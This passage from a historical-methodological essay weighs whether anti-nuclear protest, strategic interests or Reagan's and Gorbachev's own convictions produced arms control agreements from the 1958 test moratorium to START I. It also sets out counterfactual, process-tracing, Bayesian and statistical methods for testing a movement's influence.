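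- Cruise missiles at sea: the two sides exchanged declarations that they would deploy no more than 880 nuclear ones each, outside the treaty's limits and without verification.
- Mobile missiles: the United States had wanted to ban them, partly because it could not target them, but accepted a Soviet force under restrictions that made it easier to find.

American officials calculated that under a nominal limit of 6,000 warheads they could deploy as many as 9,500 and the Soviet Union about 7,000. "We want to affect their force structure," Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan. His successor, Colin Powell, said the smaller American force could do about the same damage as before. This roughly fits the strategic explanation, since the Americans gave up warheads they could spare and concentrated the cuts on the Soviet weapons they feared.

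Cameron himself thinks the anti-nuclear campaigns pushed Reagan's officials to make their opening START I proposal in 1982 and to talk about stability at all. But Powell said in 1991 that the treaty had met the administration's original goals, so the pressure seems to have affected the start and language of the talks more than their result.

### The Soviet economy and "peace through strength"

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth gave the best-known economic explanation for why Moscow signed START I, even though the treaty heavily favoured the United States, in International Security in 2000. The Soviet economy had been falling behind the West, while the armed forces and subsidies to allies took a larger share of national income than in any Western country. Advanced industry was also coming to depend on international firms and supply chains, and the Soviet bloc had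 cut itself off from them. Cutting back these commitments was the obvious response, and in their view the new ideas of the Gorbachev years spread largely because the country's economic position was so poor.

*Negotiating Primacy* supports the argument from cost for the end of the period. Gorbachev told colleagues in February 1988 that his reforms could not succeed without a significant cut in military spending. In the summer of 1991 he hurried to settle the last START issues before the G7 summit in London, where he hoped for aid. Economic need explains his haste in 1991 better than it explains his concessions in 1986. Cameron attributes those more to Gorbachev's belief that small nuclear advantages were meaningless and to his hope that Washington would make concessions in return.

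Supporters of the "peace through strength" argument go further and say that Reagan's military build-up and hard line forced the Soviet Union to give way. Brooks and Wohlforth's argument does not depend on this, since an economy can decline without pressure from an adversary. Wittner disputes the claim in History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?*, citing denials from Soviet officials. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, said American pressure "played no role. None." Georgy Arbatov, another adviser, called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said that the changes originated inside the country. Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime ambassador in Washington, believed that Gorbachev could not have launched his reforms if Reagan had remained hostile. Gorbachev himself called the claim "a very big delusion".

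These men had as much reason to deny that American missiles had influenced them as Bush had to deny that the Freeze had influenced him. Wittner discounts Bush's denial, so he cannot rely heavily on theirs. The Soviet government's actions are better evidence. After the Euromissiles arrived in late 1983, Moscow broke off negotiations, resumed its SS-20 deployments and moved submarines closer to the American coast. In late 1984, at the height of Reagan's build-up, it put a 45 per cent increase in military spending into its next five-year plan, by Wittner's account.

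Wittner goes too far, though, when he writes that no evidence for the claim has emerged from Soviet sources. Cameron shows that Soviet planners worried constantly about the new American missiles. By 1979 only about 300 of their silo-based missiles would have survived a first strike. Foreign ministry experts supported concessions in START partly to move away from these vulnerable weapons. American strength therefore influenced which weapons Moscow was willing to trade, but it does not explain why Moscow returned to negotiations in a conciliatory mood after 1985.

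### What interests leave undecided

Critics of the strategic explanation can accept nearly all of this and still object that interests seldom determine when an agreement is reached or what its terms are. The Soviet economy was weak both in 1984, when the Kremlin planned to spend more on arms, and in 1988, when it wanted to spend less. The case against missile defence was as strong in 1967 as in 1972. Cameron attributes the breakthrough of May 1971 largely to politics. Nixon had made no progress in Vietnam, needed a success somewhere and sped up the talks to show that his strategy of peace was working.

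Protest can also change what a government takes its interests to be. Laird wanted many American missile defence sites until Congress made them unattainable. He then wanted to limit how many the Soviet Union could build, although the Senate vote had not changed the military facts. A strategist could fairly reply that Laird sought an advantage throughout and only changed his method, but the change led him to ask for a different treaty.

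The strategic explanation can be tested only if the interests it cites are limited to the military balance, technology and cost. If they also include votes and popularity, the explanation fits any agreement, because a president who gave in to protesters would also be serving his interests.

In this limited form, the argument implies that agreements follow changes in the military balance or in the means of verification, whether or not people are protesting. The treaties of 1968, 1972 and 1991 fit this pattern. The argument also implies that governments exempt the weapons they value most, as the United States did with multiple warheads in 1972 and sea-launched cruise missiles in 1991, and that they leave treaties that no longer serve them. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty fits this last point, but it fits Wittner's account equally well.

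The case for strategy, technology and cost would be weaker if governments had shown restraint that their own strategists opposed or that brought nothing in return. The 1992 law that stopped American nuclear tests may be one example, because the Bush administration had wanted to keep testing. The Soviet test moratorium of 1985–87 may be another. Moscow stopped testing for a year and a half while the United States continued, and a government that looked only at the military balance would have had little reason to do that.

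## The case that Reagan and Gorbachev decided

The Soviet test moratorium of 1985–87 is easier to explain as largely Mikhail Gorbachev's own choice. He became general secretary in March 1985, wanted to stop the arms race and was prepared to act first. Supporters of the leadership explanation also attribute the INF Treaty to the unusual views of Gorbachev and Reagan. They claim that other leaders facing the same budgets, generals and protests would not have done what these two did.

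We cannot test what different leaders would have done, but there are two rough comparisons. Reagan's advisers saw the same papers and faced the same public as he did, and most of them wanted a different policy. Gorbachev's two immediate predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, faced the same missiles and the same Western protests as he did.

### Reagan and the bomb

Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, dates Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons to 1945. Lettow, who has worked on the National Security Council staff, draws on declassified papers and interviews with Reagan's officials. In December 1945 Reagan, then a film actor and a liberal Democrat, planned to read an anti-nuclear poem at a Hollywood rally, but Warner Brothers stopped him. By 1963 he was arguing that the Soviet Union could not afford an arms race and would accept deep cuts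 if forced into one. In 1967 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory briefed him on missile defence. He liked the idea but did not endorse their system, because its interceptors carried nuclear warheads.

The Freeze campaign began in 1980, too late to have given Reagan his anti-nuclear views. But he also wanted the MX missile and attacked SALT II. Lettow argues that Reagan saw the build-up as the way to abolition. This is difficult to refute, since both new missiles and offers to scrap them count as evidence for it. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks review of the government's published records, is by a writer who was sceptical on first reading Lettow's book but became convinced after 20 years of work in the documents.

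The better evidence comes from occasions when Reagan overrode the people around him. By Lettow's account, he kept the State and Defense Departments out of preparing his 1983 SDI speech because he expected them to obstruct it. He imagined the United States sharing the defence with everyone, as insurance once the missiles were gone. None of his advisers held that view of SDI, and only Shultz had any sympathy for abolishing nuclear weapons.

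On 16 January 1984, after the Soviet Union had walked out of the missile talks, Reagan gave a conciliatory speech on relations with Moscow. He said that avoiding war and reducing arms were the two countries' most important common interests, and added, "I support a zero option for all nuclear arms." Officials had discouraged him from going that far. Jack Matlock, the NSC's Soviet specialist, drafted the speech with attention to what Moscow could accept, and Reagan wrote its emotional ending himself.

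In his Boston Review essay, Wittner counts this as a success for protest, because the demonstrations of the previous autumn had rattled Shultz and the president. Reagan had also recently watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Yet when Matlock joined the NSC staff some months earlier, he was told that the president had already decided it was time to negotiate. That probably puts the decision before the largest marches, though well after those of 1981 and 1982. Protest may therefore explain the timing of the speech better than its content, since Reagan was talking about eliminating nuclear weapons and the Freeze campaign had asked for a halt to the arms race.

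### The plan of January 1986

Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 14 January 1986 with a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by the end of the century, and published it the next day. In the first stage the superpowers would halve their strategic weapons and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. From 1990 Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all five powers would scrap their short-range weapons and stop testing. They would eliminate their remaining weapons in a third stage, starting in 1995. The plan also required a ban on weapons in space, which was aimed at SDI.

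The documents in the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) show that Reagan was more receptive to the plan than several of his advisers were. Weinberger wanted to concede nothing and thought the plan was a device to kill SDI. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, called it "largely propaganda". According to Shultz, Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, opposed even holding a meeting about it because he thought the president would then order a programme to carry it out. Reagan asked, "Why wait until the year 2000 to eliminate all nuclear weapons?" On 3 February he wrote in his diary that some advisers had wanted to dismiss the plan as a publicity stunt and that he had refused.

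Most allies sided with the advisers. Margaret Thatcher called the proposal dangerous. Only Helmut Kohl's West German government supported both total elimination and the removal of all the Euromissiles. Kohl had faced the largest demonstrations of any NATO leader, but the British, Dutch and Belgian governments had faced large ones too. Shultz listed all three among those trying to talk Reagan out of the idea.

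Unlike most of the people around him, Reagan did not want to turn Gorbachev down, but he did not get his way. His reply of 22 February welcomed the goal of abolition but offered movement only on the Euromissiles, and his negotiators in Geneva had orders to refuse any discussion of the later stages. Reagan's convictions kept the idea of abolition alive in Washington, but it did not become American policy.

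### Gorbachev and the men before him

Andropov led the Soviet Union from November 1982 to February 1984, and Chernenko led it until March 1985. Under Andropov, Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks when the American missiles arrived. Under Chernenko, the government planned the large rise in military spending that Wittner describes. Within nineteen months of taking office, Gorbachev had stopped nuclear tests, proposed abolishing nuclear weapons, offered to accept inspectors and agreed to leave British and French missiles out of the count.

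Andropov and Chernenko were both dying, which weakens the comparison with Gorbachev. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, attribute the inertia of those years to the incapacity of sick old men in a highly centralized system. Gorbachev may therefore have differed from them mainly in being well enough to govern. To show that his convictions mattered, one would need to compare him with a healthy rival from 1985, but none of his rivals held the office.

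Gorbachev also built on others' work. Soviet doctrine called for the army to advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe, but General Staff studies of 1968 and 1972 concluded that it could not manage even 50 on a nuclear battlefield and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. Party doctrine required victory, so the planners kept these conclusions largely to themselves.

The abolition plan came from the General Staff too. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and a few colleagues drafted it in secret and had it nearly ready by the summer of 1985, then waited for a good moment to show it to Gorbachev. Like some of the officials behind Reagan's zero option, they thought the other side would almost certainly refuse. If the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in tanks and troops. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than Akhromeyev's group did. His spokesman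 Andrei Grachev thought Gorbachev had trapped his own military into supporting deep cuts by adopting it.

### Reykjavik

In September 1986, after the previous year's Geneva summit had produced little, Gorbachev proposed a quick meeting in Iceland or London. The Americans expected only to prepare for a later summit. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) reports that on 4 October an NSC expert predicted Gorbachev would be coy even about that later summit. The same day, Gorbachev told his staff to prepare a position with "breakthrough potential".

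The two men met on 11 October at Hofdi House in Reykjavik. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records the package Gorbachev presented. Both sides would halve their strategic arms and remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe, and the Soviet Union would make substantial cuts in the heavy missiles that most worried the Americans. For at least ten years neither would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and they would confine research and testing of space weapons to laboratories. Reagan found this encouraging but proposed replacing the ABM Treaty with a new one, under which a side that developed a working defence would have to share it.

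Military experts under Akhromeyev and Paul Nitze, a senior American arms control adviser, worked through the night and agreed on the outline of the 50 per cent cut. The next morning, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to remove all Euromissiles from Europe and to allow each side 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones on American territory. Gorbachev then asked when the United States would start making concessions.

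That left strategic weapons and SDI for the afternoon, when the two sides exchanged drafts.

| | Soviet draft | Final American draft |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic arms | Halve strategic arms |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate the rest, including bombers | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
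| Testing of missile defences | Space components in laboratories only | Whatever the ABM Treaty permits |
| After ten years | Negotiate a solution | Either side may deploy defences |

Gorbachev objected to abolishing only ballistic missiles, which would have left the United States with its bombers and cruise missiles, where it was ahead. While they were trying to match the two halves of the text, Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons. According to the US State Department's *Cold War* (1986), the American note of the session, Gorbachev replied that they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), the Soviet version, Gorbachev's reply is a little cooler: "We could say that, list all those weapons." Reagan suggested that their negotiators in Geneva draft a treaty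 for Gorbachev to sign in the United States, and Gorbachev agreed.

He then returned to the word "laboratories". The two governments disagreed about what the ABM Treaty allowed, and Reagan wanted to leave the question to the negotiators. Gorbachev said that if he destroyed his missiles while the Americans tested weapons in space, people in Moscow would call him a fool. Reagan said he had promised Americans not to give up SDI, and that right-wing critics were already "kicking his brains out". He asked for the concession as a personal favour. Gorbachev answered that he could have understood a request to buy more American grain, but not this. They left without an agreement. Reagan wrote in his diary, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell," according to Klein on History.com.

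SDI hardly existed when Reagan and Gorbachev argued over it, and Gorbachev's scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat it cheaply. Reagan's personal beliefs made the offer of abolition possible, but his equally personal attachment to SDI prevented the agreement. Shultz and Nitze doubted that SDI would work and wanted to trade it for cuts in Soviet missiles. A president who shared their view might have secured a treaty, though one that fell short of abolition.

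The exchange about abolishing all nuclear weapons was also brief, and the Americans may have dropped the idea before they got home. In his television address the next day, *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (White House, 1986), Reagan described an offer to eliminate ballistic missiles. The directive he signed on 3 November left out his words about all nuclear weapons, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that giving up even the missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces. By 30 October the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, had moved towards allowing SDI tests in the air and on the ground, though not in space, but the Americans were already retreating from what they had said in Iceland.

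### Why then and not earlier

If Lettow is right, Reagan had wanted abolition since 1945, and he had been president since January 1981, so his conviction alone cannot explain why the treaties came in 1987 and 1991. Lettow replies that Reagan was waiting for a partner, and that his administration was already looking to a younger generation of Soviet leaders in its secret directives of 1982 and 1983. The explanation then depends on Gorbachev and on why he was free to act. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not have made his offers there a year earlier and might not be able to a year later. He did not say why, but the remark suggests that something besides his own beliefs had changed.

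Those who stress economic strain think it would have pushed any Soviet leader the same way. Gorbachev told the Politburo on 14 October that an agreement would have helped the country's social and economic development, "And this is the main thing" (*Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU*, 1986). But he also ruled out touching the defence budget and dismissed the American belief that an arms race could exhaust the Soviet Union, perhaps to reassure his colleagues. Fear of an expensive race in space could also explain his stand on the laboratories. But the strain already existed under Chernenko, so it explains why Gorbachev wanted relief better than it explains why he sought it through disarmament.

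Wittner and others who credit the movement can accept that both leaders mattered and still argue that protest gave them political cover and ideas. Some evidence from Washington supports this. When Gorbachev's plan arrived, Reagan wrote that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down", which suggests that he was thinking of the public. At the meeting of 3 February James Baker, then treasury secretary, reminded his colleagues that they were competing for world opinion. At Reykjavik, however, the critics Reagan feared were conservatives, and he refused the deal three weeks before congressional elections. Gorbachev told the Politburo that the summit had opened "a whole wide field of possibilities" among anti-war movements, but he was describing an audience to win over, not a source of his policy.

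Better evidence would separate the three explanations. The economic argument would be stronger if drafts of similar concessions had circulated in Moscow under Chernenko, or if Gorbachev's rivals had favoured them. Akhromeyev was already working on the abolition plan when he told a colleague about it soon after March 1985. It therefore matters when he began, but researchers cannot check because the General Staff's archives remain closed. The case for the movement's influence would be stronger if papers written before a decision showed either leader giving protest as a reason for it.

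The most useful evidence that leaders decided the outcome is a concession Gorbachev forced on his own side. In April 1987 he agreed to include a new missile, the SS-23 or Oka, in the INF Treaty. The Soviet military had tested it to only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's 500-kilometre minimum, and the Western marches had mainly concerned other weapons, the planned American Pershing II and cruise missiles and the Soviet SS-20s. Gorbachev brought Akhromeyev into the meeting with Shultz only after making the concession. Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, called it a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot landed a light aircraft next to Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. The Soviet Union then had to destroy 239 Okas. Shultz had threatened to deploy similar American missiles in Europe if the Oka stayed, which could suggest a strategic motive for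 the concession, but Gorbachev's own generals knew of the threat and still wanted to keep the missile.

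## How the influence of a movement can be tested

Gorbachev's concession on the Oka missile is unusually informative because his own generals opposed it and few people in the West had marched against the missile. Most decisions are less informative. In 1958 the protests, the advice of Eisenhower's scientists and his own interest in arms control all pointed towards a test ban, so any of the three could explain the result.

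There is only one history to study. A medical researcher can give a drug to half the patients and a placebo to the rest, but nobody can rerun 1958 without the marches to see whether Eisenhower and Khrushchev would have acted differently. Interest groups, parties, the mass media and public opinion also act on policy at the same time as movements do, as Kolb points out in *Protest and Opportunities*. A reviewer of Marco Giugni's book *Social Protest and Policy Change* notes that the things that provoke movements also produce pressure inside institutions, shifts in opinion and changes of policy. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. The obvious one here is danger, since a war scare can lead to both mass protests and arms negotiations.

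Officials and activists are unreliable judges of a movement's influence, and both can overstate or understate it. Bush denied in 1992 that he had listened to the Freeze campaign, but governments can also exaggerate a movement's influence. In December 2011, as the last American troops left Iraq, a White House official telephoned David Cortright to say that the withdrawal "would not have been possible" without anti-war activists. The official ran the office that dealt with progressive groups and so had reason to be generous, though Cortright thought the compliment was probably true. Some activists claim credit for a treaty that governments would have signed anyway, while others, like the German Greens in 1987, see only their defeat.

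Scholars also tend to study large movements and famous treaties, so their work cannot show how often similar protests achieved nothing. This bias may sometimes lead them to underestimate protesters' influence, because a weapon that a government abandoned early can seem in hindsight bound to fail, and nobody then credits its opponents.

### Counterfactual comparison

A counterfactual is what would have happened without the protest if everything else had been the same. To use one well, a historian has to name a particular decision, remove only the protest, and ask who else would have pressed for the same thing. The best starting point is a plan the government had already made, which the historian can compare with the result. For example, the Pentagon planned twelve missile defence sites, and the ABM Treaty allowed two.

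Charlie Harrison has made numerical estimates of the influence of protest in short reviews of campaigns against technologies ranging from genetically modified crops to nuclear weapons. Harrison estimated that protest raised the chance of Reagan's shift towards arms control in the 1980s by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the treaties that followed by 5 to 15 points. The estimate for Sweden's decision to give up its bomb programme in 1968 was 1 to 15 points. Each review took only two to four hours, and Harrison, who has taken part in protests over AI, warned that the reviews might have missed important factors.

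The lower figure for the treaties makes sense, since a treaty requires a second government and many more steps than a change of tone. The higher figure, for the change of tone, depends heavily on what Reagan would have done without the Freeze. Harrison's evidence includes Reagan telling Shultz in 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to Andropov that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Readers who accept Lettow's account that Reagan had wanted abolition since 1945 will think the shift was fairly likely without the Freeze and will lower the estimate.

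Harrison's original formula also contained an error. It measured the influence of protest as 100 per cent minus the chance that the event would have happened without the protest. A reader objected that this assumes the event was certain once the protest had taken place, when it might still not have happened.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president has a 30 per cent chance of opening talks without protest and a 50 per cent chance with it, and he opens them. Under the original formula, the protest's influence is 70 points, although it added only 20. If the protest had instead annoyed him and cut the chance to 25 per cent, and he had opened talks anyway, the result would still be 70 points. Harrison accepted the objection and redefined influence as the chance with protest minus the chance without it. The reader thought the mistake had inflated the estimates by an unknown amount. If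 so, they still overstate the protesters' influence unless Harrison also lowered the ranges.

The amount by which protest raises the chance of talks also differs from the chance that protest was necessary for talks that took place. Suppose that, with protest, the president opens talks in 50 of 100 possible histories, and that in 30 of those 50 he would have done so anyway. If protest never puts him off, it raises the chance of talks by 20 points, from 30 to 50 per cent. It was necessary, however, in 20 of the 50 histories with talks, or 40 per cent. Wittner's claim about past treaties concerns whether protest was necessary, whereas a campaigner planning a march cares more about the 20-point increase.

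### Process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal claim within one case by following the documents from the supposed cause to the decision. According to an article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014), a hypothesis must pass a hoop test to remain in contention, while passing a smoking-gun test is enough to confirm it. The website BetterEvaluation is slightly more cautious about the smoking-gun test. On its account, passing strongly supports an explanation and weakens its rivals but does not rule them out. Failing makes the explanation less likely, though it may still be true.

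The test moratorium is a good example. On 24 March 1958 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, suggested that Eisenhower announce that the United States did not intend to test for about two years after its upcoming series. The intelligence agencies expected Khrushchev to announce a halt of his own within days, which would be awkward for the Americans. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, Dulles argued that "good world opinion was vital to our cause in the long run".

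If protest helped bring about the moratorium, officials should have worried about foreign opinion before Eisenhower made his offer in August. The memo shows that they did, so the movement thesis passes a hoop test. The memo is not a smoking gun, because "world opinion" could mean marchers but could equally mean allied governments, neutral states at the United Nations or newspaper editors. The officials' immediate worry was that Khrushchev would act first.

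Other papers show that the phrase proves little by itself. *Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster* notes that the next day Admiral Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and an opponent of a halt, reported that Dulles now agreed with him. The meeting had adopted neither man's paper. A month earlier, in a *Memorandum to the President* (1958), an adviser had complained that people saw a halt as "forced from a reluctant United States by the pressure of righteous world opinion", and had proposed a campaign to explain the risks of stopping. Concern about opinion could lead an official to recommend either a halt or merely better publicity for continuing.

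The strategic explanation passes its own hoop test. According to a US State Department record of another discussion in the same debate, James Killian, the president's science adviser, reported that the United States would lead in warhead development after that year's tests. His panel thought an adequate inspection system was possible. A government that was ahead and could check on its rival had a military reason to stop testing. In the same discussion, Strauss doubted that a halt would win much favour abroad.

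Stronger evidence would show officials acting against their own preferences because of the public. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958) records that on 10 July the two men discussed "growing pressure from the point of view of foreign relations" for some move towards stopping tests. Eisenhower suggested adding any tests that were really needed to the current series, since a political decision was probably coming soon. Later that summer Dulles rejected a plan for limited testing as inadequate to "the international situation" and recommended a conditional halt. He said his department had reached this view "regretfully", because it would have liked testing to continue (US State Department record). This comes closer to decisive evidence, since he was giving up something he wanted. But the pressure he described was international,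 and further evidence would be needed to connect it to the marchers.

### A worked example

Bayesian reasoning is a way to estimate how much a piece of evidence should change one's mind. One starts with the odds one would give a claim before seeing the evidence. One then estimates how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and multiplies the odds by the ratio of the first estimate to the second.

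The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a historian thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that protest was necessary for a test halt, or odds of 1 to 3. She then finds a memo in which an official mentions world opinion. The memo is weak evidence because officials often talk about opinion. She would expect to find one like it 90 per cent of the time if protest was necessary and 60 per cent of the time if it was not. Dividing 90 by 60 gives 1.5, and multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises them only to 1.5 to 3, or 33 per cent.

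Strong evidence would be a document written before the decision in which the president says that he would rather go on testing but the demonstrations have made it impossible. A historian might have only a 30 per cent chance of finding anything so frank if protest was necessary for the decision, and a 3 per cent chance if it was not. Finding such a document would therefore multiply the odds that protest was necessary by 10. If she had put those odds at 1 to 3, they would become 10 to 3, a probability of 77 per cent.

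| Clue (invented figures) | Chance of finding it if protest was necessary | Chance if it was not | Belief if she finds it | Belief if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo mentioning world opinion | 90% | 60% | 33% | 8% |
| President says demonstrations forced him to stop | 30% | 3% | 77% | 19% |

The last column shows why a hoop test is still useful. Finding the weak clue barely supports the movement thesis, but its absence would almost rule the thesis out. Finding the strong clue would support the thesis much more, and failing to find it would weaken the thesis only slightly.

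If both clues turned up and were independent, the historian would multiply the starting odds of 1 to 3 by 1.5 and then by 10, which gives odds of 5 to 1, or 83 per cent. But such clues are seldom independent. A president who blames demonstrations will probably have advisers who write about public opinion, and five memos from one worried official are closer to one clue than to five. Missing papers count against a claim only if the archive is open, so the absence of documents from the Soviet General Staff's closed files is not evidence.

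The starting odds have to come from outside the calculation. Someone who begins at 5 per cent would reach only 34 per cent after finding the strong clue. Still, the two readers would know that they disagreed about the starting odds, not the document.

### Statistical time series

Statisticians can examine many years, rather than the single decision a historian follows, and ask whether policy changed after protest rose. The most relevant work of this kind is political scientist Marco Giugni's *Social protest and policy change* (2004), which compares ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland from 1975 to 1995. His "antinuclear" movement is the one against nuclear power stations. He counts the Freeze campaign as part of the peace movement, along with protests over Central America and the Gulf War, so his results for "antinuclear" protest don't measure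 the effect of protest against nuclear weapons.

*Useless Protest?* (Giugni 2007) gives the American results in more detail. Giugni counted protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the New York Times, leaving out lobbying and public statements. For the peace movement, he measured policy by defence's share of federal spending. He then tested whether the number of protests in one year was related to the change in spending in the next, and whether protest worked through politicians or public opinion. The coefficients below measure the strength of each link, and a minus sign in the spending rows would mean that spending fell.

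| From one year to the next | Coefficient | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Peace protests and defence spending | +0.45 | Yes, at the 10% level |
| Peace protests and politicians' pro-peace statements | +0.45 | Yes, at the 10% level |
| Peace protests and the number of people calling defence spending too high | +0.16 | No |
| Politicians' pro-peace statements and defence spending | +0.09 | No |
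| Public opinion and defence spending | −0.33 | No |

Defence spending tended to grow faster after years of heavy protest, the opposite of what the marchers wanted. It did not fall even when protest coincided with Democratic strength in Congress or favourable public opinion. Protest against nuclear power, however, was associated with lower nuclear output when public opinion was also favourable, and ecology protest was associated with higher federal environmental spending when politicians spoke up for the cause. Giugni concludes that movements have little effect on policy by themselves, and that foreign and military policy is the hardest for them to influence.

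Reagan's build-up probably both provoked the protests and kept defence spending rising. The marches themselves are unlikely to have raised the budget. Giugni had only about twenty yearly figures, too few to control for other causes, and he argues that controls would probably have made the movements look even weaker. That would be true if the omitted causes had made protest look more effective than it was. But a build-up that increased both protest and spending would make protest look less effective, and could hide a real restraining effect.

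Defence spending is also a poor measure of arms control. Reagan could open talks or sign the INF Treaty without changing the budget much, and Giugni acknowledges that the measure is indirect. His findings mainly concern what governments buy. Knopf's statistical study, which did find an effect of protest, was about the American decision to seek talks, so both studies can be right. Giugni's one positive result for the peace movement, an increase in sympathetic statements, fits the view that protest changes what politicians say more easily than what they do.

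### Comparison across countries

Comparing governments that face the same weapon in the same year comes closer to having a control group. For example, the Dutch and West German governments made different decisions on the Euromissiles, and the difference depended more on votes in parliament than on the size of the crowds.

Comparisons between countries work best for deployment, which each country decides for itself, and badly for treaties between the superpowers, because there is no second pair of superpowers to compare. The cases are also not really separate, because allied governments watched each other, and a delay in The Hague could affect the argument in Brussels. Italy and Switzerland, two of the countries Giugni compares, had no nuclear weapons of their own to bargain with.

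Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, re-examined the three countries with a different technique. They identified 30 periods of strong or weak protest, coded each yes or no for strong protest, favourable public opinion, allies in parliament and later policy change, and looked for the combinations that preceded change. Strong protest was not enough in any of the countries without help from public opinion or allies. For the peace movement, they coded the American period of 1981–83, at the height of the Freeze, as strong protest with no change in military policy, and 1987–89 as weak protest followed by change.

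Cortright would probably call that a delayed success. But the authors looked for military change only two years after each spell, so they could not tell a delayed success from a change that Gorbachev had made possible. Their results by country are less certain. In Giugni's statistics, the combination of protest, opinion and allies worked best in the United States and worst in Italy, while in the new analysis it fitted Italy best. The authors suggest that Italian polling data missing from the earlier study may explain the difference. They also chose their cut-off for parliamentary allies partly to reduce the number of contradictory cases, so it is unwise to rely on the ranking of countries.

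### Questions for each case

None of the four methods is strong enough to settle a case, but they fail in different ways, so a claim that survives several of them deserves more confidence. Together they suggest six questions to ask about any decision:

- Which of the five outcomes changed, and what had the government planned to do before the protest grew?
- Did the people who made the decision know about the protest and discuss it beforehand?
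- Did anyone who opposed the step give way, and did that person name the public as the reason at the time?
- What else changed in the same months, such as a crisis, an election, a new weapon or a new leader, that could have moved both protest and policy?
- What did governments do where the weapon and the danger were similar but the protest was weaker, or where it was just as strong and the politics were different?
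- Without the protest, would the decision have come anyway, come later or taken another form?

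## Did protest bring about the test moratorium of 1958 and the treaty of 1963?

American officials had worried about foreign reactions to their nuclear tests for years before Dulles proposed a halt in March 1958. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," Eisenhower told the National Security Council in May 1954, less than three months after the Bravo explosion, according to Burr and Montford. In a June 1955 memo, Dulles wrote that the United States could not resist popular and diplomatic pressure for arms limits without losing the good will of its allies and the support of many Americans. Wittner (2008), in *Why Today's Peace Activists Should Not Be Discouraged*, quotes the memo and lists polls from 1957 and 1958 in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured a test ban, 76 per cent of the British backed an agreement to end tests, and 89 per cent of the Japanese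 wanted a worldwide ban on testing and making nuclear weapons.

Much of this alarm came before the organized movement in the West, though Japan already had a mass campaign. SANE published its first newspaper advertisement in November 1957, and CND's first Aldermaston march, at Easter 1958, took place about two weeks after Dulles made his proposal. Wittner argues that campaigners, and famous critics of testing such as Albert Schweitzer and Bertrand Russell, helped to create the alarm. They probably did, but the fallout that killed a Japanese fisherman would have frightened people without a campaign. Fear of fallout could therefore have influenced both the protesters and the governments, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of protest.

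### From Dulles's proposal to Eisenhower's offer

The officials who met on 24 March 1958 dropped the idea of a two-year halt partly because they worried about how allies would see it. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said allies might conclude that the Americans had become frightened. According to the U.S. State Department record, Dulles worried that a sudden announcement would embarrass Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, and Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, before their political opponents. A week later the Soviet Union announced its own halt. Eisenhower replied on 8 April that Moscow had just finished a series of tests "of unprecedented intensity", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, but he offered to work with the Soviet Union on the technical problems of policing a ban.

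Dulles tried again on 26 April, at a meeting with four outside advisers. In his summary for the president, *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958), he warned that the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years unless it soon showed that it favoured reducing arms. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, shared Strauss's doubt that a halt would win over foreign opinion. Robert Lovett, one of the advisers, expected a quarrel over inspection that would make the Americans look obstructive. He and another adviser, John McCloy, supported an announcement for a different reason. They hoped it would reduce pressure for a summit with Khrushchev, where they feared the West would agree to stop testing and get nothing on Germany or Eastern Europe.

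Dulles then recommended halting tests, subject to inspection, once that summer's were over. In the State Department copy of his memo, he wrote that the political losses from more testing appeared to outweigh the "slight military gains". He added Killian's argument that further tests would help the Soviet weapons programme more than the American one. According to Wittner, Eisenhower telephoned his agreement the next morning.

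Foreign opinion had been just as hostile in March, when Eisenhower dropped the idea. Since then, Moscow had stopped testing, and a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had reported to Killian on the American lead and on inspection, though it warned that underground tests would be hard to detect. Dulles based his argument on foreign opinion, but he won it only after the Soviet halt had made the matter urgent and the scientists had made an American halt look safe.

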